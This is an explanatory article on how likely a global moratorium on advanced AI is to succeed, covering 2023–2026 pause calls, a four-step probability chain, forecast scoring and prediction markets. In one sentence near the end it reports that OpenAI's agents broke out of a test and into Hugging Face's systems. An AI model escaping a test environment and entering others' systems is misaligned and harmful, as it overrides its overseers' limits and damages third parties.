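# How likely is a global moratorium on advanced AI to succeed? Expert probability estimates and what they rest on

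## What counts as success, and what a probability of it means

A global moratorium on advanced AI would be a binding or enforced international halt to training or deploying AI systems beyond a stated threshold. None exists as of early December 2026. The proposals concern frontier models, the AI systems at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Most aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that competing companies and countries will not stop on their own. Opponents answer that a halt would give the lead to whichever state ignored it, and would delay benefits in medicine and elsewhere.

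Forecasters, AI researchers and arms-control practitioners have given different probabilities that a global moratorium on advanced AI will succeed. They disagree partly about what is likely to happen, but a good deal of the difference arises because some take "success" to mean a signed treaty and others a safer world.

### Calls for a halt, 2023 to 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asks all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
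- October 2025: Researchers, public figures and members of the public sign a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the signatories in the tens of thousands.
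- By September 2026: More than 1,200 employees of AI companies sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Semafor.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a three-step plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).
- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
- 25 September 2026: The United States announces a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.
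- 29 September 2026: President Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
- 5 November 2026: METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. OpenAI later found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, Mother Jones reported.
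- November 2026: Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, urges developers to pause or substantially slow, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, quotes the post on his blog, thezvi. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, makes a similar case in a podcast and three public lectures.
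- 30 November 2026: Anthropic delays pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability.

### Moratorium, pause and pacing

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, have drafted a detailed treaty for a moratorium, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the draft's figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from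 early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so new training runs of that size would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

"Pause" is a broader term that covers any temporary halt, including a voluntary one by a single company, such as Anthropic's delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has put off pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei has warned that he will extend the delay if security work has not gone far enough by January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also held back the general release of new advanced models. Neither Anthropic's pause nor OpenAI's in September obliged any rival to do anything.

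Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Amodei wants pacing, which he writes in his September essay "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to safeguard each model and that outside evaluators confirm the work. For example, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

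OpenAI's proposal falls between these categories. The company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, and it suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. As a voluntary standard among companies, this is pacing. If governments made it binding everywhere and no developer could demonstrate the safeguards, it would amount to a moratorium until one did.

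Reporters and commentators often use words like "pause" and "moratorium" loosely. Semafor wrote of industry leaders joining calls for a pause, though the letter they had signed asked for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly said that Amodei was not calling for a moratorium. Summaries of Christiano's position varied. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, said he was asking laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and research secrets. Rob Wiblin, introducing the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), said he thinks "we should probably slow down now". Mowshowitz said he was calling for a pause until alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend,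 is in much better shape. These views are not wildly different, but only some would count as a call for a halt, and none is plainly a call for a moratorium. Counting headlines about pauses would therefore overstate support for a moratorium.

### Four steps to success

A moratorium has to get through four steps before it has done what its supporters want: adoption, compliance, duration and risk reduction.

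Adoption means that the necessary states agree to the moratorium, but which states are necessary is a matter of judgement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and they expect most to follow once Washington and Beijing lead. These are rough guesses from 2025, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist. A forecaster who talks of "adoption" may mean either a US–China agreement or near-universal membership, which are very different events.

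Compliance means that the states that sign the agreement also keep it. Few will hold back on trust, so they will want verification, a way to check on one another. Scher and colleagues base theirs on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute comes from expensive, specialised chips with a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count the chips. The draft agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Research into better algorithms is harder to detect, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for that.

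The nearest thing to a trial run of verification in 2026 took place inside one company, and it was only partly encouraging. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with the company's cooperation, Mother Jones reported. Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. States would have the same motive to withhold evidence, and more to hide. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original November start date and its postponement. It also granted that some delay probably did occur, since Anthropic had disclosed one in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is weak verification, though better than none.

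Duration means that the halt lasts long enough, and people differ by more than a factor of ten about how long that is. Scher and colleagues envision a halt that could last decades. Amodei, writing about a slowdown rather than a halt, thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. A moratorium that collapsed after three years would meet the shorter standard but not the longer one.

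A moratorium could pass the other three steps and still fail to reduce risk, which is its purpose. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have failed in this way. He asked at the time what anyone would do with the extra time, since the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argues that today's models can teach them a great deal. Amodei runs a company that kept training models through 2023, so he is not a neutral judge of that year, but he is right that extra time helps only if somebody can use it. Risk could also rise again below the threshold. Algorithms improve, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP some years from now will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, and they admit that new methods could weaken the agreement.

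A forecaster also has to say which risk the moratorium is supposed to lower. The Scher draft is mainly meant to keep AI systems from escaping human control, with less misuse, unemployment and war as secondary benefits. Its designers accept that it would open some new paths to authoritarian power. "Lower" has to mean lower than the risk would have been without the moratorium, and nobody will ever observe that level directly.

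Separating these steps clarifies some well-known statements. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is mostly a claim about adoption and compliance, while "undesirable" is a claim about what would follow even if those went well. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, and it applies to a halt that some countries ignore. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. The answer matters because someone who thinks a universal halt would be good but unlikely should give a low probability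 for adoption and a high one for risk reduction, and someone who thinks it would be bad might do the reverse.

### One forecaster, four honest answers

Suppose a forecaster holds the following views. The numbers are invented for illustration and are nobody's estimate.

- There is a 25% chance that the necessary states adopt a moratorium.
- If they adopt it, there is a 60% chance that they comply.
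- If they comply, there is a 50% chance that it lasts long enough.
- If it lasts long enough, there is an 80% chance that it lowers the risk it was meant to lower.

The chance of getting through all four steps is the product:

0.25 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.06

| Question put to the forecaster | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the necessary states adopt a moratorium? | 0.25 | 25% |
| Will they adopt one and comply with it? | 0.25 × 0.60 | 15% |
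| If they adopt one, will it get through the remaining steps? | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 | 24% |
| Will they adopt one that gets through every step? | 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 | 6% |

All of these figures are honest, and the forecaster holds the same view in every row. A newspaper could report "a one in four chance of an AI moratorium" and "a 6% chance that a moratorium works" from the same interview. The 25% and the 24% are close only by coincidence. The 25% is the chance that governments adopt a moratorium, and the 24% is the chance that it works if they do.

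No single step in the example looks hopeless, but the product is small. This is a reason to be careful with long chains, because anyone can lower a probability by splitting an event into more steps and taking a little off each. The arithmetic is valid only if each number assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying four estimates made without that assumption will usually give the wrong product because the steps are correlated, since the conditions that lead states to sign may also lead them to comply.

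In this chain, a moratorium that states keep for five years and then abandon also counts as a failure, the same as one that never begins, although those five years might have been worth having. The 6% is the chance of full success, and the chance of some benefit is higher.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

The 6% is an unconditional probability, the chance that something happens with no condition assumed. The 24% is a conditional probability, the chance that something happens given that something else does. Dividing one number by another converts between them. If S is success at every step and A is adoption, then

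P(S given A) = P(S and A) ÷ P(A) = 0.06 ÷ 0.25 = 0.24

The probability of success given adoption is different from the probability of adoption given success. The second is uninformative because it is always 100%, since a moratorium cannot succeed unless states adopt it.

Forecasts about AI very often depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat the forecast. Patel reported Christiano's view that there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, on the current trajectory and "absent any slowing down". The AI Futures Project's dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. To turn Christiano's figure into an unconditional one, a reader needs two more numbers: the chance of a slowdown, and the chance of such a superintelligence if a slowdown happens. With invented values of 20% and 5%, the unconditional probability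 is (0.80 × 0.33) + (0.20 × 0.05), or about 27%. The difference from 33% is small here, but it grows as a moratorium becomes more likely, so the condition matters most to people who expect one.

### Degrees of belief, and how to score them

A probability in this field is subjective. It expresses a person's degree of belief, since the next twenty years will happen only once and we can't count how often a moratorium occurs. One way to measure that belief is to compare two bets. Suppose one bet wins a prize if states adopt a moratorium, and the other wins the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is one of the 25 red ones. Someone who is indifferent between the bets gives adoption a probability of 25%. Two people can look at the same evidence and reach different probabilities without either making an arithmetic error, but each person's own probabilities must follow the rules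 of probability. For example, someone who gives 10% to adoption can't coherently give 15% to adoption followed by compliance.

A degree of belief also changes with events, including those the forecaster's audience brings about. Amodei objects to people who picture AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people choose to do. Likewise, a 25% chance of a successful moratorium is what someone believes now, and a summit or a serious incident could change that estimate within a week.

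Even if probabilities are opinions, we can test how good a forecaster is at giving them. One test is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 25% chance, about a quarter of them happen. A single outcome therefore rarely discredits a forecast. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, recalls the 2016 US election, in which Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure of Hillary Clinton. Trump's win should have reduced Silver's credibility a little and theirs much more.

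The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives adoption a 25% chance scores (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if no moratorium is adopted and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if one is. Someone who forecasts 50% for everything always scores 0.25.

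Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 25% but says 10% to sound hard-headed has an expected score, given that belief, of (0.25 × 0.81) + (0.75 × 0.01) = 0.21. Saying 25% gives (0.25 × 0.5625) + (0.75 × 0.0625) = 0.1875, the lowest possible.

The score is much less useful for judging forecasts of a moratorium, because that question will resolve only once. Suppose one forecaster gives full success a 6% chance and another gives it 1%. If it never happens, they score 0.0036 and 0.0001, a gap too small to distinguish from noise in any normal set of questions, even though the first forecaster thought success six times as likely. Evidence about whom to trust therefore has to come from the same people's record on other questions that resolve often and soon, and skill at those may not carry over. Conditional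 forecasts are even harder to evaluate, because someone who gives a moratorium a 24% chance of success if states adopt one will be scored only if states do adopt one.

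## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Several websites publish regularly updated probabilities for AI pauses and treaties. Each question has a deadline and resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. This makes the probabilities easier to interpret than an estimate given in an interview. But the questions deal almost entirely with adoption, the first of the four steps to success, so a question about an international moratorium can resolve as yes even if the moratorium collapses a month later.

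### How each platform produces a number

Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities, which they can change at any time, and earn points for accuracy instead of betting. The site displays the median forecast, with more weight on recent forecasts. A few extreme forecasts barely move the median. When 81 people had answered the question *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, the median was 4.0% and the mean was 6.7%, because a minority had given much higher probabilities.

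Traders on Manifold use mana, a play currency, to buy Yes or No shares. Each share pays one mana if its answer turns out to be right. Software on the site is always available to trade, and it raises the price of Yes as people buy it. The displayed probability is the price of Yes after the latest bet.

Polymarket traders use real money to buy Yes contracts, which pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of about 40%. Traders can also sell before the market closes, so a price is partly a guess about what later traders will pay. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* describes a day trader who bet on Google to have the month's best AI model. He bought contracts at about 40 cents and sold them at 87, profiting from other traders changing their minds rather than from the final result. Kalshi, a US exchange,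 works in much the same way.

### Odds on an international agreement

Of all the questions, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* comes closest to a true moratorium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) It stood at 23% in March 2026, with nine traders. To resolve Yes, a formal and public agreement or coordinated policy must exist before 1 January 2034 and meet four conditions:

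- **Substance.** The policy halts the training of frontier systems beyond a defined threshold, or sets strict limits on compute or capability that clearly aim to prevent AGI. It has to be binding or enforced.
- **Scope.** It applies to frontier systems, which a FLOP threshold or a similar proxy could define. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count.
- **Actors.** Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt it, or a smaller "coercive coalition" does.
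- **Enforcement.** Governments back it with real measures, such as chip controls, inspections, penalties or plans to shut down illegal training runs.

Unusually, the criteria allow a coercive coalition, such as the United States and the European Union, to adopt the halt on its own if it explicitly commits to enforcing the halt against everyone else. That commitment requires both diplomatic pressure, such as sanctions or export controls, and credible statements that the coalition will escalate, perhaps with cyber or military action. The market could therefore resolve Yes even if China rejected the moratorium outright. If the coalition's intentions are unclear, the market defaults to No.

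Some proposals already include parts of what the market requires. Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026) reported that at the end of November Amodei said the state should be able to suspend training when a developer's safety measures lag behind its models, and called for tighter restrictions on chip exports to China. Even if Washington did all of that, the market would not resolve Yes, because there would be no general halt and no threat against countries that kept training. The criteria also contain nothing about duration or compliance, so the market would still resolve Yes if governments announced a halt in December 2033 and dropped it in January.

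Other questions cover weaker or shorter-dated events. In early 2025, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* listed a related market on whether an international pause would be in effect on 1 January 2028. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, so an agreement only to share information about training runs might qualify. Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* includes a later copy of this question and a related one about signing such a treaty. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* is weaker still, since it requires only three G7 members.

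| Question | Deadline | Crowd | Probability | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: "Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development" | End of 2033 | 9 traders | 23% | March 2026 |
| Manifold: "Will an international pause on large AI training runs be in effect" | 1 January 2028 | – | 5% | Early 2025 |
| Metaculus: US and China "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" | 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | – | 20% / 30% / 37% | October 2024 |
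| Metaculus: same question | 2030 / 2035 | 22 forecasters | 16% / 25% | August 2025 |
| Metaculus: such a treaty "signed by the US and China" | 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | 26 forecasters | 26% / 40% / 50% | August 2025 |
| Metaculus: "a new international organization focused on AI safety", with three G7 countries | Before 2029 | 86 forecasters | 35% | July 2026 |

All these figures predate OpenAI's partial training pause of August 2026 and the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September. They are the latest published copies, and today's values may be quite different.

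The Metaculus treaty forecast for 2030 fell from 20% in October 2024 to 16% in August 2025, probably mostly because a treaty had ten fewer months to happen. If the chance per year had stayed constant, the forecast would have fallen to about 17%. The same adjustment takes the 2035 forecast from 30% to 28%, so the actual drop to 25% may show some real loss of confidence. With only 22 forecasters, though, a handful of people could have caused that drop.

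### Do the numbers fit together?

Most of the gap between the two Manifold figures, 5% and 23%, comes from their different dates. If a moratorium were equally likely to arrive in every year, 23% by the end of 2033 would mean a little over 3% a year, or about 6% by the start of 2028, close to the 5% that traders gave. The wording also differs. The 2028 market requires a pause to be in effect on one particular day, while the 2033 market counts a moratorium that has already ended. The match isn't exact, because traders set the 5% a year earlier, with more time left, but the two figures don't contradict each other.

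The Manifold estimate is harder to reconcile with Metaculus's forecasts for a US–China treaty. A moratorium that the United States and China joined by treaty would itself be a treaty controlling AI development, so it can't be more likely than such a treaty. Metaculus has no figure for the end of 2033, but a straight line between 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035 gives roughly 22%. So a few Manifold traders gave a strict, enforced halt about the same probability that Metaculus forecasters gave any US–China treaty that at least monitors AI development.

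The criteria explain part of this. Manifold accepts coordinated national policies as well as treaties, and the coercive coalition doesn't need China. The word "party" also matters, because a state usually becomes a party to a treaty only when it ratifies, which can take years or never happen. The sister question on signing has higher figures, and a straight line between them gives about 37% for the end of 2033. Even then, about three in five of the treaties (23 ÷ 37) would have to be outright halts to account for the 23%, unless the other routes contributed a good deal.

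If a quarter of the treaties the two countries join amounted to an enforced halt, which seems generous given how little a treaty needs to do to qualify, such treaties would contribute 0.25 × 22%, or 5.5%. The remaining 17.5 percentage points must come from halts outside any US–China treaty. Washington and its allies would therefore have to be about three times as likely to impose a halt without China's agreement, under threat of escalation, as to negotiate one with Beijing, which is hard to believe. Metaculus lists possible active US opposition to AI safety agreements among the main factors lowering its forecast for a new safety organisation, and a government with that attitude is unlikely to lead a coercive coalition either.

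The seven months between the two copies explain little of the difference. Opinion may have shifted after the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but the same shift should have raised the odds of a treaty. A simpler explanation is that the estimates come from different people, nine traders on one site and 22 forecasters on another, and nobody has much incentive to reconcile them. Metaculus's figures fit a 5% to 10% chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033 better than 23%, but if the nine traders are right, Metaculus's treaty figures are far too low.

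The 35% forecast for a new international organisation is compatible with Manifold's price for a moratorium. Assuming a constant yearly chance, that price implies about a 9% chance of a moratorium before 2029, and the organisation would need neither the United States nor China. Forecasters there named an AI disaster as something that could force governments to cooperate. A disaster may be the most likely way to get a moratorium, but the Metaculus collection includes a 78% forecast, from 34 people, that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

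### The test case: a laboratory pause before 2026

Only resolved questions can show how accurate these crowds are. The clearest one on pauses is the Metaculus question about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It opened on 1 March 2024 and would have resolved Yes if any of the three had announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, citing safety. The pause could have been of any length, as Manifold noted in its version of the question, and the company could have chosen its own size limit. A moratorium would be much harder to achieve because it needs governments, enforcement and rivals' consent.

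Forecasters still thought it very unlikely. Metaculus showed 5% from 82 forecasters in October 2024. A later copy of the page showed 2.5% from 85 forecasters, with half of the forecasts between 1% and 5%. Manifold copied the question and promised to settle it the same way. Its price was 12% in late 2024, with 57 traders, and later fell to 4%, with 59.

None of the three companies is known to have announced such a pause before the deadline, so No was the right answer, though this is an inference from the news rather than Metaculus's ruling. The forecasters deserve some credit, because open letters and public alarm in 2023 could easily have led them to overestimate how soon a company would act.

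In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave No a 95% chance and Manifold traders gave it 88%. The No outcome favours Metaculus only slightly, by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.88, or 1.08. Dozens of similar questions would have to resolve before anyone could tell which group forecasts better.

The forecast also had a deadline, and OpenAI slowed its training less than eight months after it, in August 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, with the company's largest planned training run on hold. Kazinform's *OpenAI взяла паузу в обучении ИИ-моделей из-за рисков кибербезопасности*, citing Reuters, added that smaller training and test runs continued.

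It is debatable whether this would have satisfied the Metaculus wording. OpenAI chose which reinforcement learning to stop based on the model's purpose rather than its size. But it stopped its largest run for safety reasons and let small ones continue, which is close to pausing everything "above a certain size".

Either way, the 5% was no guide to 2026. It covered 14 months, so it amounts to about 4% a year, and extending that rate gives roughly a 3% chance for the period in which OpenAI acted. OpenAI's action could have been a rare surprise, but more likely the situation changed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found its next model more dangerous than it had expected. The forecasters judged 2024 and 2025 correctly, but a low forecast for a quiet period is little help in predicting what happens once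 such incidents begin. Governments would probably need a larger shock of that kind before they agreed to a moratorium.

### Company pauses in 2026

Other markets covered the period of OpenAI's pause, which makes them a harder test. Kalshi's opened in December 2024 and runs to the end of 2026. Under its contract terms (Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*), the market pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. This condition is extremely loose. In a February 2026 copy of the market page (Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*), one trader calls the question weird because companies "routinely pause development" over safety concerns.

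Under a literal reading of the contract, then, the chance of a Yes was close to 100%. Yet ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) gives a price of 10% on 3 June 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gives 13% that month. Traders seem to have been betting on the narrower question of whether the New York Times, Kalshi's source for the outcome, would report a pause dramatic enough for Kalshi's staff to accept. OpenAI's August pause fits the contract on a plain reading. If Kalshi accepts it, a 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

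A similar Manifold question, *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, stood at 25% with three traders in May 2026. It counts delays to product releases as well as training pauses, but only at companies with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares in August, so it's unclear whether it had a market capitalisation, and a trader who correctly predicted the pause could still have lost because of that definition.

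On 10 October, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40%, the platform's best-known price in this field. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that this was too high to ignore, but it did not give the market's rules or the amount of money in it. It is unclear how Polymarket settled the market, but No seems likely because no Anthropic training pause in October is publicly known. The company announced its delay to pre-training on 30 November, a month after the deadline.

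The 40% was probably too high for October, but it was not an absurd estimate for Anthropic. In August the company had ruled out a pause, citing a 186-page safety report, according to the Russian article *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (2026). Three months later it postponed training its next model. That delay was not obviously a pause in training, since Anthropic's smaller research runs continued, and the two sides of the bet might well have disagreed about whether it counted.

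Orrery's *The market moved* reports that in July, Polymarket traders gave a 31% chance that the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. Unlike the pauses above, this would be compulsory, but it would restrict the use of one company's product in one country and would not stop anyone from training a new model.

| Question | Deadline | Crowd or money | Probability | Date of copy |
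|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic "pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" | Before 2026 | 82 forecasters | 5% | October 2024 |
| Metaculus: same question | Before 2026 | 85 forecasters | 2.5% | Undated, later |
| Manifold: same question | Before 2026 | 57 traders | 12% | Late 2024 |
| Manifold: same question | Before 2026 | 59 traders | 4% | Early 2025 |
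| Manifold: "Will OpenAI pause capabilities R&D voluntarily" | Before 2027 | – | 16% | Early 2025 |
| Manifold: a major tech company will "publicly pause or limit AI development due to safety concerns" | Before 2027 | 3 traders | 25% | May 2026 |
| ClearMarket, from Kalshi: major AI companies "pause research for safety reasons" | Before 2027 | About $5,000 | 10% | 3 June 2026 |
| Orrery, from Polymarket: "US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model" | End of 2026 | $10,400 | 31% | July 2026 |
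| 24/7 Wall St., from Polymarket: "Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month" | End of October 2026 | – | 40% | 10 October 2026 |

### What distorts the numbers

The most obvious weakness is low participation. When ClearMarket recorded Kalshi's pause market, traders had exchanged $4 in the previous 24 hours. By contrast, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported $6 million on a single Polymarket contract about the date of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

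In a thin market, one person can set the price. The simplest version of Manifold's software keeps a pool of Yes shares and a pool of No shares, and holds the product of the two pool sizes constant. If each pool has 100 shares, the price is 50%, and a single bet of 50 mana on Yes moves it to 69%. Someone who disagrees can push it back, but only if they are watching the market. Manifold's laboratory question fell from 12% to 4% while its number of traders rose by two.

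Long deadlines can also make prices less accurate, because a bet locks up money until the market resolves. Suppose a real-money exchange had listed the 2033 moratorium in March 2026, and a trader gave it a 10% chance. If government bonds pay 4% a year, a dollar due at the start of 2034 is worth about 74 cents today. The trader should buy Yes only below 7 cents (0.10 × 0.74) and buy No only when Yes costs more than about 34 cents (1 − 0.90 × 0.74). Between those prices, bonds are the better investment, so the trader would have no financial reason to move the price, whether it was 10, 23 or 30 cents.

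Some platforms reduce the problem by paying interest on money in open bets. Manifold's traders bet with play money called mana, so they give up no real interest, but mana in an eight-year market can't be used in one that settles next week. The distortion has little effect on short-dated questions such as the October one on Anthropic.

Catastrophe distorts prices in a stranger way. Many supporters of a moratorium think that without one, superintelligence may kill everyone or upend the economy, and in that case a winning No bet is worthless. Take a trader who gives a moratorium a 10% chance and thinks that otherwise there is a 50% chance of catastrophe before the payout. For this trader, the chance of collecting usefully on Yes is 0.10, and on No it is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. The price at which the two bets are equally attractive is

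0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45) = 0.18

so the trader would buy Yes at anything below 18%, despite believing 10%. The size of the effect depends on how worried the traders are. On Metaculus, 140 forecasters gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Putting 2% in place of 50% changes the 10% hardly at all. But people who bother to trade on AI moratoria are probably more worried than average. Nobody has measured how much this raises the price of Yes, though it does push in the same direction as the suspiciously high 23%.

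A trader also has to predict how a market will be resolved. In late 2025, Polymarket's customers bet more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its US platform by the end of the year. It opened the platform quietly to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether that made it "live", and the dispute went to a vote on a blockchain, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). Manifold's market is even more open to dispute, because its coalition route depends on whether a threat of cyber action is "credible".

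Platforms can also withdraw a market. In October 2026, amid public criticism, Polymarket removed a market on whether prosecutors would charge several men accused of raping a student, after traders had put in more than $450,000 (Associated Press, *Polymarket removes contract allowing users to wager on fate of Cornell students*). Later that month, it halted international trading for about an hour because of a security breach at a supplier (Associated Press, *Polymarket paused international trading after a security issue involving a third-party provider*, 2026). The halt was brief, but someone who bets on an outcome in 2033 is also betting that the platform, its rules and its regulators will still be in place.

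Pause markets are also unusually vulnerable to insider trading, since a few executives decide the outcome. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* describes a similar case, in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, objected to bets on the words President Trump would use because one person determines the result. In July a White House teleprompter operator had made more than $100,000 on such bets. Kalshi bars employees of the AI companies from its pause market, which makes the market fairer but excludes the people who know most. Insiders who break such rules can make a price more accurate, but usually only just before the event, too late to help anyone plan.

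Finally, publicity about a market's price can move the price. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, described an example in Blockworks' *Thursday links*. During a Virginia election, unverified claims about exit polls moved the markets, social media accounts announced the move as breaking news, and the announcement moved the markets further. Polymarket similarly publicised its own price in a post about Anthropic, and a financial site turned the post into an article for investors. Whether the article brought in more Yes bets is unknown.

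### The case for using the crowds anyway

Large markets have done well on some hard questions. On the morning of the 2024 US election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 62% chance when national polls had Kamala Harris ahead by one point, according to The Block's *Polymarket resolves US presidential election winner bets* (2024). Analysts at GSR, a crypto trading firm with an interest in the answer, pointed to academic studies that found prediction markets more accurate than surveys or expert opinion. Analysts at Kaiko had doubted that even that market, which attracted more than $3 billion, had enough liquidity. One election proves little, and the success of a market with billions of dollars in it doesn't show that a market with nine traders is accurate.

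A better reason to use crowd forecasts on this topic is that their questions are precisely defined. The Manifold criteria for a moratorium have gaps, but they specify which countries must join and what counts as enforcement. Few experts who talk about a "pause" are that specific. When two forecasts on these sites conflict, a reader can compare the rules, work out how much of the conflict they explain, and dispute the rest. The 23% forecast looked too high after this kind of comparison.

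The crowds also update quickly, and they sometimes agree without an obvious reason to. Metaculus's unpaid forecasters and Manifold's play-money traders started well apart on the laboratory question and ended at 2.5% and 4%. Because people can copy forecasts when both platforms ask the same question, the agreement isn't fully independent, but it is still more reassuring than either figure alone.

Metaculus questions with dozens of forecasters should get the most weight in a current estimate. Long-dated prices on thin markets are very rough, but sudden movements in short-dated prices deserve attention. For example, a jump to 40% in October was worth investigating even if that figure was wrong.

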